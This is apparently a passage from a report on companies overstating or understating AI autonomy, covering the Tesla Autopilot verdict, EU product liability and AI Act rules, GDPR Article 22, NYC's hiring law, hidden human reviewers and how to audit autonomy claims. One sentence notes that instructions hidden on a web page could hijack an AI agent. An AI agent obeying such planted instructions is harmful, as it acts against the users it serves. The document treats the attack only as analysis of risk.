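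The victims themselves had not relied on any of Tesla's statements, which defeated one of their claims, but the marketing could still count in others.

| Claim against Tesla | How inflated marketing could matter | Judge Bloom's ruling in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | The false statement is itself the wrong | Dismissed, because the victims had not relied on it |
| Failure to warn | It makes a danger less obvious, so the maker has to warn of it | Went to the jury |
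| Defective design | It raises the safety that ordinary buyers expect | Went to the jury |
| Defective manufacture | It doesn't | Dismissed, because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from its design |
| Punitive damages | It is evidence that the maker disregarded a known danger | Went to the jury |

Florida law doesn't require a company to warn people about an obvious danger. Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which might not be obvious to someone who had heard the name and Tesla's claims. The test is what a reasonable person would think, so it didn't matter whether McGee had heard them himself. She also found that the messages on the car's display were closer to instructions than warnings, because they didn't mention injury or death.

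A company can therefore become liable partly because of an advertisement that neither the driver nor the victim saw. That is reasonable, because bystanders have rarely seen the marketing for the car that hits them, and most couldn't use it in court if they had to show they had relied on it. But an advertisement that McGee never saw can't have made him look away from the road, so the victims still had to show that something about the car contributed to the crash.

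### What Autopilot contributed

Under Florida law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The victims' experts, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, criticised Tesla for doing too little to keep drivers attentive, for letting them use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and for not making the car brake or warn McGee when it detected the obstacles.

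Tesla (2025) answered each point in a motion after the trial. It said that of more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only one, a Cadillac, restricted it to approved roads, and only four used a camera to watch the driver. It also said that emergency braking at the time was designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and that no car would have stopped with the driver's foot on the accelerator. The victims had evidence that Tesla could have done more. In 2017 federal accident investigators had recommended limiting such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and Cadillac had shown that this was possible.

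Moore's most persuasive suggestion was to disable automatic steering for a week after three forced shut-offs. This would have needed no new sensors, and Tesla's records contained 23 signs that McGee was misusing the system. The argument about braking was much weaker because McGee was accelerating. The ban still might not have saved Benavides. Both experts accepted that McGee could have been distracted by his phone while driving without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without using Autopilot.

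The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, the driver, 67%. Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, had by contrast predicted that the carmaker would probably face primary liability when drivers misplace their trust in partially autonomous systems, perhaps with a reduction for the driver's own fault. The verdict does not show how much of Tesla's share came from the name, the warnings or the design, so it isn't a finding that the word "Autopilot" caused the crash.

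### The damages and the appeal

The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's 33% share was $42.6 million. According to Insurance Journal, $19.5 million of that went to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. McGee had already settled with them. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

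In a ruling made public on 20 February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

Tesla mainly argues that McGee alone caused the crash and that carmakers don't insure the world against reckless drivers. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups add that ordinary buyers in 2019 knew they had to monitor such a system and would not have expected it to take over from a driver who was accelerating. The groups are probably right about the accelerator, but their claim about what buyers knew is harder to accept because many drivers in the 2018 telephone survey misunderstood the name "Autopilot".

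The groups also warn that companies will abandon safety features if juries punish them for adding some but not others. This is a serious objection to the claim that the car should have had better brakes, but a poor one to using the marketing as evidence, because a company can add a safety feature without exaggerating what it does.

Tesla also objected that Musk's statements were about future cars and prejudiced the jury. Some were predictions, such as his 2017 suggestion that owners would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years. But his statements about radar and Autopilot's safety record described cars Tesla was already selling.

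The dispute over punitive damages may matter more than the one over fault. Florida allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and in cases against carmakers its courts require a disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law firm, argues that a company can't be that culpable if it followed industry standards, tried to reduce misuse and was less to blame than someone else. A Florida appeals court had rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, in February 2025. Bloom considered *Banner* different because that court had ruled at an earlier stage, without similar evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it.

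Florida caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. The $200 million punitive award against Tesla is within the cap if the court compares it with the full $129 million in compensatory damages, but not if it compares it with Tesla's $42.6 million share. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to use the smaller figure if it doesn't overturn the verdict altogether, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

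| Possible result of the appeal | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.8 million | $170.4 million |
| Constitutional limit of one to one, as the Foundation proposes | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.2 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
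| Judgment for Tesla | None | None | Nothing |

Robertson recommends that customers sue for fraud or breach of warranty when a carmaker overstates a car's autonomy, so that the company bears some of the cost before anyone gets hurt. This advice is hard to follow when each customer has lost too little to justify the cost of suing alone.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, would probably have helped the victims in a case like *Benavides*. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers earlier products, so for some years courts may apply different rules to identical robots sold a month apart.

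Both directives treat a product as defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and both require courts to consider how the seller presented it. A court can therefore count a name like "Autopilot" or the words "fully autonomous" against the maker. According to the new directive's preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a manual that requires constant supervision is a weaker defence for a company that advertises autonomy.

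The main change for AI companies is that software now explicitly counts as a product, whether it comes inside a device or runs in the cloud. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. A maker can also be liable for a defect that arises later because of an update it controls, or because it failed to supply an update needed for safety. Free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt.

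The directive also treats shared fault differently from Florida law. If a defect and a third party's conduct both cause an injury, the maker owes the victim full compensation and can then try to recover some of it from the third party. On the Florida jury's figures, Tesla would have owed all $129 million in compensation instead of $42.6 million, although the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

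Once victims have made a plausible case, a court can also order the company to disclose the evidence it holds. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can still try to rebut that presumption. These rules could matter a great deal when the only record of a remote operator's actions is on the company's servers.

But the directive covers death, injury, property damage and lost personal data, so somebody who paid for an automatic service and got a manual one can't use it to recover the price. It also covers products, not human services as such. If a person steers a properly working robot into somebody, the robot may not be defective. The directive does treat a digital service as part of a product that can't function without it. A victim might argue that this includes remote operation, but the argument is untested.

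### Blaming the machine

A company that has presented its software as an independent actor may be tempted to do the same in court. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought tickets at the normal price and applied afterwards, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

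In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

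Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, the claim that failed in *Benavides*. The difference is that Moffatt had personally relied on the false statement. Other courts need not follow this small-claims decision, and Air Canada hadn't explained its argument in detail. But accepting that argument would have been absurd, because Moffatt could not have recovered the money from a chatbot.

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault, and the victim still has to prove the rest of the case. AB 316 would therefore not have stopped Tesla from blaming McGee, and it doesn't help victims discover that a supposedly autonomous system had a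 human operator.

### Too much blame, or none at all

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that the wrong person would get the blame for a machine's actions, and the philosopher Andreas Matthias worried that nobody could be held responsible for them.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human. Her argument has roughly four steps:

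1. Designers, managers, software and operators share control of an automated system.
2. The automation handles the routine work, so the operator gets little practice and takes over mainly when something has gone wrong.
3. After an accident, people look for an individual who was in charge, and the operator is the most visible candidate.
4. The operator therefore takes more blame than their control justified, and the others take less.

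One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. They made serious mistakes, but accounts that blame only "pilot error" leave out how the system made those mistakes more likely.

Blaming an operator doesn't always create a moral crumple zone. McGee had plenty of control, since he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up. A better example is the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. She was looking at her phone and eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, which had built the system and assigned her to watch it alone.

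Matthias set out the opposite problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004):

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience after people start using it.
3. Its makers and users therefore can't always predict or control what it will do.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
5. For some of the harm that learning machines do, then, nobody is responsible.

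The first premise is the easiest to challenge. Somebody who releases a machine knowing that it is unpredictable has chosen to take that risk, like the owner of a dangerous dog. The second premise doesn't apply to every modern AI system, because many developers stop training a model before they release it. But such a model can still surprise its developers, so the third premise may hold even when the second doesn't. The law can also make a company pay without deciding whether it was to blame, as it does under strict product liability. This compensates the victim but doesn't answer Matthias's moral question.

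### When the machine had an operator

There is no responsibility gap if a person was secretly doing the work. Suppose a worker at a shopping app like Nate sends a parcel to the wrong address. The worker chose the address, and the company selected, trained and supervised the worker. Matthias's third premise is false for that order, because people could predict and control what happened. Outsiders who don't know about the worker may wrongly conclude that nobody was responsible.

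The gap closes only for the decisions the person made. If software handles 95 orders and workers handle five, having those workers doesn't help anyone predict what the software will do with the other 95.

Approval is harder to classify. A worker who approves one action every 30 seconds formally controls every action but has too little time to foresee what each will do. Calling that worker the decision-maker closes what Matthias calls the responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. But it does so by creating what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a person with little control over a system is blamed for its failures. It would be fairer to hold the company responsible for designing a job that nobody could do properly.

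A company that hides its human operators can deflect blame onto unpredictable software until someone discovers them, and then onto the worker who pressed the wrong button. Civil law limits the second tactic, because employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work. This limit is weaker if the operators work for a contractor, especially one in another country.

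### A delivery robot injures a pedestrian

Suppose a company operates pavement delivery robots made by another firm and advertises them as "fully autonomous". One knocks over a pedestrian at a crossing and breaks her hip. She sees only the robot, which looks the same whether software or a person is controlling it.

| What the robot was doing | Likely main defendant | Evidence she needs |
|---|---|---|
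| Driving itself | The manufacturer, for a defective design | Sensor data, software version, test results and a safer alternative design |
| Following remote advice | The operating company, for the adviser's mistake or poor training | The robot's question, the images the adviser saw, the answer and its timing |
| Under teleoperation | The operating company, for the remote driver's negligence | Steering and braking commands, video, signal delay, and the driver's training and workload |

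If the robot was driving itself, the advertising may help the pedestrian's claim. A court could find that people were entitled to expect a "fully autonomous" robot to notice a pedestrian without help. She could also sue the operating company if it had sent the robot somewhere the robot wasn't designed to go.

If the robot was following advice, responsibility may be shared. Suppose it stopped, asked whether the crossing was clear, and moved off after an adviser wrongly said it was. The adviser's mistake resembles the remote agent's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. But if the robot's own sensors could detect the pedestrian, its software should have rejected the answer, and the manufacturer may be liable too. The pedestrian therefore needs to know what the robot and the adviser could each see at that moment.

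If a person was steering the robot remotely, the case is much closer to an ordinary road accident. The injured pedestrian doesn't need to prove the software was defective, because the software wasn't steering. The remote driver's employer is the obvious defendant, unless the video froze or the brakes failed. The false advertisement probably didn't cause the injury, but it could matter if she stepped out because she believed the robot would stop by itself.

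The advertisement can still ruin her case by leading her to sue the wrong defendant. If she believes it, she will sue the manufacturer and pay an expert to look for a fault in the software. Suppose this takes six months, and the operating company deletes its remote-control records after 90 days. By the time the expert reports that the software was working properly, the company will have deleted the evidence of what the remote driver did. Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence it knew it had to keep, but she can't ask it to keep a remote driver's records if she doesn't know there was one.

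Victims may struggle to get evidence even when they know what to ask for. Electrek reported that in October 2025 the judge in *Benavides* sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims didn't exist. In its motion two months earlier, Tesla had pointed out that the court had previously rejected the accusation that the company withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith.

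The pedestrian should therefore ask both companies at once for a record of who or what controlled the robot throughout the minute before the collision. A record of only the moment of impact could miss a late change of control. McGee's car travelled about 46 metres after Autopilot switched itself off, and a record that began at the collision would have shown only a human driver.

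## How false autonomy claims distort risk assessment and regulation

A false claim of autonomy can mislead safety assessors and regulators before anyone gets hurt. If they don't know that people are checking a system's work, they will credit the software with a safety record it couldn't have achieved alone. They may also apply the wrong rules, because several laws depend on how much of a decision a person makes. Those laws also give companies a reason to claim more human control than there is.

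### How hidden reviewers improve the record

Suppose software makes errors in a share e of its outputs. People secretly review a share r of the outputs before customers receive them, and correct a share c of the errors they see. Outsiders then observe this error rate:

observed error rate = e × (1 − r × c)

If the software gets 10% of its outputs wrong, and reviewers check 70% of the outputs and catch 90% of the errors in them, they remove 63% of all errors. Customers see an error rate of 10% × 0.37 = 3.7%. If the company stops the review, the rate goes back to 10%, even though the software is the same. A service that produces 100,000 documents a day would go from 3,700 faulty ones to 10,000.

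A company might stop human review to save money, or because its contractor goes out of business. Customers can also end it without knowing it. A hospital might choose a transcription program because the online version has a good record, then install it on its own computers, where the company's reviewers never see the output.

The formula assumes that the chance of review doesn't depend on whether an output contains an error. Most companies would try to improve on that by sending reviewers the outputs to which the software assigns the lowest confidence. When this works, the service makes fewer errors, but its record becomes more misleading about how the software would perform without review. If reviewers still see 70% of outputs but these contain 95% of the errors, the observed rate falls to 10% × (1 − 0.95 × 0.9), or about 1.5%. Ending the review would then multiply the errors by almost seven,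 compared with less than three in the original example.

The formula also assumes that the software keeps receiving the same mix of cases, that outsiders notice every remaining error, and that reviewers never spoil a correct output. The last assumption is doubtful. In Austin, the Waymo car had stopped correctly for the school bus until a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks and tended to occur when the AI was better than the person.

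Reviewers can therefore make very good software look worse than it is. Suppose the software's error rate is 1%, and reviewers wrongly change 2% of the correct outputs they see. With the other figures as before, customers would see an error rate of nearly 1.8%.

An assessor who knows the share of outputs that people review (r) and the share of errors they catch in those outputs (c) can calculate the software's own error rate by dividing the observed rate by (1 − r × c). If the company discloses that it reviews 70% of outputs but not how many errors the reviewers catch, an observed rate of 3.7% means that the software's own rate is between 3.7% and 12.3%, assuming the reviewers add no errors. If the company discloses neither figure, the assessor can conclude only that the software's rate is at least 3.7%.

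Trends are even harder to interpret than a single figure:

| What changes | Software's error rate | Share reviewed | Share of errors caught | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 70% | 90% | 3.7% |
| Orders double but the number of reviewers doesn't | 10% | 35% | 90% | 6.9% |
| Reviewers get tired | 10% | 70% | 60% | 5.8% |
| The software gets worse and the company reviews more | 15% | 90% | 90% | 2.9% |
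| The software improves and the company reviews less | 8% | 35% | 90% | 5.5% |

In the last two rows, the public record changes in the opposite direction from the software's performance. A regulator that tracked complaints would therefore investigate the company whose software had improved and look favorably on the one whose software had become worse.

In a documented case at Presto Automation, human work hid what the software could do on its own. Workers entered every drive-through order on the company's original system, so the accuracy of those orders was not evidence of how the software would perform without them. Robotaxis, unlike drive-through orders, affect people's safety, but nobody outside the companies can account for human help when judging the software, because all seven companies declined to give Senator Markey their intervention rates.

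### Hazards that an assessor misses

An assessor who believes that a service has no human workers won't ask about their shifts. For example, a company might sell a camera for older people who live alone and say that its AI detects falls and calls an ambulance, when in fact the software flags possible falls and a call-centre worker looks at the video and decides whether to call.

Suppose an assessor tests a fall-alarm service by staging ten falls on a Tuesday afternoon, and the company calls within two minutes each time. During a heatwave, 300 alarms arrive almost at once. If 20 workers are on duty and each alarm takes two minutes, the last person waits about half an hour. An assessor who thought the service was fully automated might have tested whether it had enough computing power for 300 alarms, but not whether it had enough staff. The heatwave may also keep some workers at home, which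 would make the wait longer.

Fatigue causes a different failure, in which the worker answers promptly but wrongly. Someone who has dismissed 200 false alarms in a night may dismiss a real one. The assessor's ten staged falls wouldn't reveal this unless they took place at the end of a long shift. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a study of when supervision of AI works, groups the influences on it into the system's technical design, the individual overseer and the working environment. All three can change the share of errors the overseer catches, so an assessor can't treat that share as a fixed property of the product.

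A failed internet connection is also a hazard. If the camera's maker says the AI runs inside the device, the assessor may conclude that it will keep working when the home's connection fails. But the flagged video can't reach the call centre without a connection. A delay could be serious for somebody lying on the floor, even if it would hardly matter for storing a video.

The assessor will also misjudge the privacy risk. For software, it makes sense to ask about encryption and whether the company trains its models on customers' recordings. When strangers watch video from a bedroom, the assessor also needs to know how the company vets them, whether they can photograph the screen, and which country they work in.

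### Hazards that look larger than they are

The same assessor will overestimate some of the dangers of automation. Software can repeat one mistake in thousands of homes within seconds, whereas workers watching separate videos tend to make different mistakes, and more slowly. Instructions hidden on a web page could hijack an AI agent, but they will probably do nothing if a person fills in every order by hand, as allegedly happened at Nate.

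Human review reduces the hazards of automation only for the outputs that people check. If they check 70% of the outputs, the other 30% have all the usual hazards, and the company may drop the reviewers next month. An assessor who discovers hidden workers should still assess the software hazards.

False claims of autonomy can also make a technology look more advanced than it is. A regulator who mistakes a teleoperated robot for an independent one may work on rules for autonomous household robots when the robots still need operators, and neglect rules for the operators who watch through their cameras. Elsayed argues that AI washing misallocates resources and that unverified claims can provoke a regulatory backlash, but draws on research into greenwashing and other digital technologies and doesn't measure these effects. The distortion is therefore plausible but not demonstrated. Exposed hoaxes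 may instead lead officials to dismiss true reports about agents, though that effect is also unmeasured.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models and AI systems, and it defines the systems partly by their autonomy. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quote the Act's definition of an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions.

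The words "varying levels" set no minimum automation rate, so a company can't avoid the Act just by having a person approve each output. But the system must infer something, so an app that only passes orders to clerks probably isn't an AI system under this definition, even if the company advertises it as one.

The Act puts extensive duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring. Developers have to manage the product's risks, document how it works and declare that it meets the requirements before they sell it. There are exemptions, and these are where a company can gain by describing its software as less autonomous. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, the official text of the rule, a system used for one of the listed purposes can avoid the high-risk category if it is meant to do one of the following:

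- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a person has already done
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that falls under one of the listed purposes

None of these exemptions is available if the system profiles people, which means evaluating their personal characteristics automatically.

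Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person to the process doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, because it doesn't change what the system is for. This makes it difficult for the seller of a program that ranks job applicants to argue that it only "prepares" a recruiter's decision. The kind of human involvement can still help to show that a task is narrow or preparatory.

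A small difference in what a program does can affect whether it is exempt. A program that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications may be exempt. If it works out the necessary qualifications itself from a general description of the job, it isn't performing a narrow procedural task, even if the recruiter signs off the result, because its output determines who is qualified to apply.

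The guidelines also make it risky to tell customers one thing and regulators another. A system's intended purpose includes what its maker says in sales materials, and the European Commission says that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the system's overall presentation promotes them. A company that advertises its software as a way to "replace your screening team" would therefore undermine its claim that the software only does preparatory work.

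This is a sensible safeguard, but nobody knows yet how well it will work. The guidelines were still a draft in May 2026 and aren't binding. Companies classify their own systems, though they must document their reasons if they claim an exemption. The rules for the listed uses don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Rules for AI built into regulated products follow on 2 August 2028.

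### Decisions made "solely" by machine

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision.

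A company can avoid these duties if a person makes the decision, so it has a reason to say that a person decides and to design the process to look that way.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with one version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that somebody will repay a loan. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but called the details a trade secret. It also said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

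Article 22 applies only to a decision that is solely automated and significantly affects the person. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and it accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. As for the effect, the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Calculating the score was therefore itself an automated decision when lenders relied heavily on it.

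The Court's reasoning about loopholes applies well beyond credit. If the score had counted as only a preparatory step, SCHUFA could have refused to explain it because the bank made the decision, and the bank couldn't have explained it because SCHUFA had the method. Both could have described their own parts truthfully, and the applicant would still have had no explanation. The CJEU said in its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), that such scoring is "prohibited in principle" when clients give it a determining role. It left the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

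The ruling doesn't settle how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. Suppose a bank's clerks approve 30% of applicants with low scores after looking at their files. The score would then have much less influence than it did in the SCHUFA case. If they approve 0.1%, the clerks make little difference, but the bank could still point to cases in which they overruled the score.

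The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

A lender that advertises instant AI decisions but secretly has clerks make them is probably outside Article 22. Its customers would still think they had a right to ask for human intervention, and the lender could refuse them a second opinion only by admitting that its advertisement was false.

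### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test so far of a rule that depends on how much a machine contributes, because it has been in force since July 2023. It requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have them independently audited and to publish the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different races and genders.

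The law covers a tool only if employers use its output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", according to the definition quoted in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). The city's final rule narrowed this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

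Suppose an employer ranks candidates on a software score, an interview and a work sample. The law applies if the score has a weight of 34% and the other two have 33% each, but not if all three have equal weight. The software has almost the same influence in both cases, and outsiders can't see the weights.

Employers have published very few audits. Only 19 appeared in the law's first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find by early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering about 2% of the Fortune 500.

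These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Employers decide whether their own tools are covered, so a missing audit could mean that an employer is violating the law or that the law doesn't apply. The title *Null Compliance* refers to this problem. Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote the study, said that employers had "almost unlimited discretion" over this decision, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that some employers have said their tools are outside the definition, but also that many employers don't have data on applicants' race and gender, which makes an audit difficult for reasons unrelated to autonomy.

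State auditors found more potential violations of New York City's AI hiring law than the city did, but they didn't establish how many resulted from understated autonomy. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduced. It also relied on complaints, which applicants are unlikely to make about a tool they don't know exists.

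The New York evidence therefore shows that a regulator can't enforce such a rule if it has to take employers' word for what their software does. It's plausible from this evidence, but not proven, that employers understate the software's role to avoid audits.

### Humanwashing

"Humanwashing" means claiming human oversight that is nominal or ineffective. Unlike hiding workers, it understates how much the system does alone. Wilson and colleagues apply the term to the phrase "human in the loop", which companies and policymakers use to reassure people without explaining what the human does.

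Their argument begins with two meanings of "in the loop". A person operating a robot remotely is part of a real loop, since information travels from the sensors to the person and instructions travel back to the motors. Being "in the loop" about a friend's plans only means hearing about them. The phrase suggests that a reviewer of automated decisions has control, but the reviewer may only receive information.

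A company that says "a person reviews every decision" is claiming that r in the error formula is 100%, but it hasn't said anything about c. The claim can be true even when the review prevents almost no errors. If the software is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 2% of those errors, customers still see an error rate of 9.8%.

Wilson and colleagues say that rules which exempt systems with human involvement encourage companies to say a human is involved and explain no more. Their example is the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025. They also quote the researcher Ben Green's view that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. The incentive is real, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how many companies respond to it. The team proposes to survey people who review AI decisions, asking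 among other things how often they overrule the software, which would provide much better evidence.

People still have some GDPR protection once a human is involved in a decision, so it goes too far to suggest that they have none. Article 22 and the right to an explanation of the logic may not apply, but the company still needs a lawful reason to process the data, and the person can still ask to see it. Losing those rights is still serious, because somebody refused a job usually wants to know why, and they can't learn that from a copy of their own CV.

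### Opposite claims to different audiences

A company can now gain by overstating its software's autonomy to buyers, who will pay more for software that replaces staff, and understating it to regulators, who may require less of software that assists staff. The clearest documented example is Tesla, which described its system as driver assistance in letters to California regulators while its marketing suggested that the car would drive itself.

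A seller can describe the same product as automated to customers and as human-controlled to regulators without saying anything false, which makes the practice hard to punish. Suppose a hiring program scores 1,000 applicants and shows the top 50 to a recruiter, who interviews ten and hires one. The seller tells employers that the program "automates 95% of screening" and tells a regulator that "a person makes every hiring decision". Both claims are true, because no one looked at the other 950 applicants and the recruiter chose whom to hire.

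But the second statement is about the successful candidate, and the people most likely to need protection are the 950 whom the software rejected, for whom the automation rate was 100%. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment "without any human intervention" as an example of what Article 22 covers, so each rejection could count as an automated decision even though the hiring as a whole did not. The program would also probably be high-risk under the AI Act, because it filters applications, and New York's rules would cover it if the employer relied on its score alone to choose the 50.

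A regulator can avoid the confusion by asking separately who rejected applicants and who hired them, then comparing the answers with what the seller told its customers. Advertising is easy to check, and a company that has claimed to replace recruiters will have to explain the contradiction if it then says that recruiters make all the decisions.

### Layoffs attributed to AI

When an employer says that AI caused its layoffs, it is also making a claim about autonomy, because it implies that software now does the work without the people who used to do it. That may be true, but the employer might also have lost customers, hired too many people earlier or moved the jobs elsewhere.

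Suppose a company has 100 people answering customers' questions. Demand falls by 20%, and new software settles 40% of the remaining questions without human help. The company now needs 48 people, so it dismisses all 100, hires 48 contractors in another country and announces that AI has replaced its support team. If a government counts all 100 jobs as lost to AI, its figure will be more than three times the true one, because software replaced only 32 of them. Another 20 were lost to lower demand, and 48 moved abroad. The government may then pay for retraining on the assumption that nobody needs this kind of work any more, when the immediate problem is that the company has moved it to cheaper workers.

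Even an honest employer couldn't give a single correct figure for the rest, because the number of job losses "caused by AI" depends on which cause the employer counts first. If the fall in demand is counted first, it accounts for 20 lost jobs and the software for 32 of the remaining 80. If the software is counted first, it accounts for 40 and the fall in demand for 12, which gives the same total of 52.

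Employers also have reasons to misstate why they cut jobs. Blaming AI can make a shrinking company look efficient to investors, while blaming weak demand may avoid angering workers and customers who dislike AI. Public statements could therefore overstate or understate AI's effect on employment, and collecting more of them won't remove the bias. A false claim could mislead employment policy, but proving that one had would require evidence both that the software wasn't doing the work and that officials had acted on the claim.

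A rule requiring employers to disclose whether AI was a reason for layoffs would collect the same statements more formally. It would be more useful if employers also had to report when the software was deployed, what share of the work it completed without human help before and after the layoffs, and how many contractors they had hired since. Those figures would reveal cases like the company with 48 new workers abroad.

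The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a broader study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. If the researchers rely on employers' own accounts of which tools they use and how much those tools decide, they will have the same difficulty as the officials who enforce the city's hiring law.

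## How to check a claimed level of autonomy

A capability score can't show whether a company has overstated its system's autonomy, because it measures what the system can do under test conditions and doesn't record who does the work after deployment.

An AI agent's test results can differ greatly from how long it works unattended in practice, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) illustrates. METR, a group that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In actual use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of work before the agent stopped lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one in 1,000 lasted longer than 42 minutes. These figures aren't directly comparable, because METR measures how long a person would need and Anthropic measures how long the software ran,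 but the usual stretch of unattended work was still far shorter than five hours.

A low test score is more useful to an auditor than a high one. If software completes only 60% of a fair sample of a company's tasks in a test, but the company says it completes 97% of them in service, people are probably doing some of the work credited to the software. A score of 99% would be consistent with the company's claim, but also with the company not having deployed the software. Even the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, can't show whether a particular company relies on such agents.

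### Reading the code

An inspector can learn a lot about an agent without running it. This costs little and avoids the risk of the agent doing damage during a test. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. They looked for settings that control how independently an agent runs. One setting, for example, determines whether an agent asks a person for input after every step, only about when to stop, or never.

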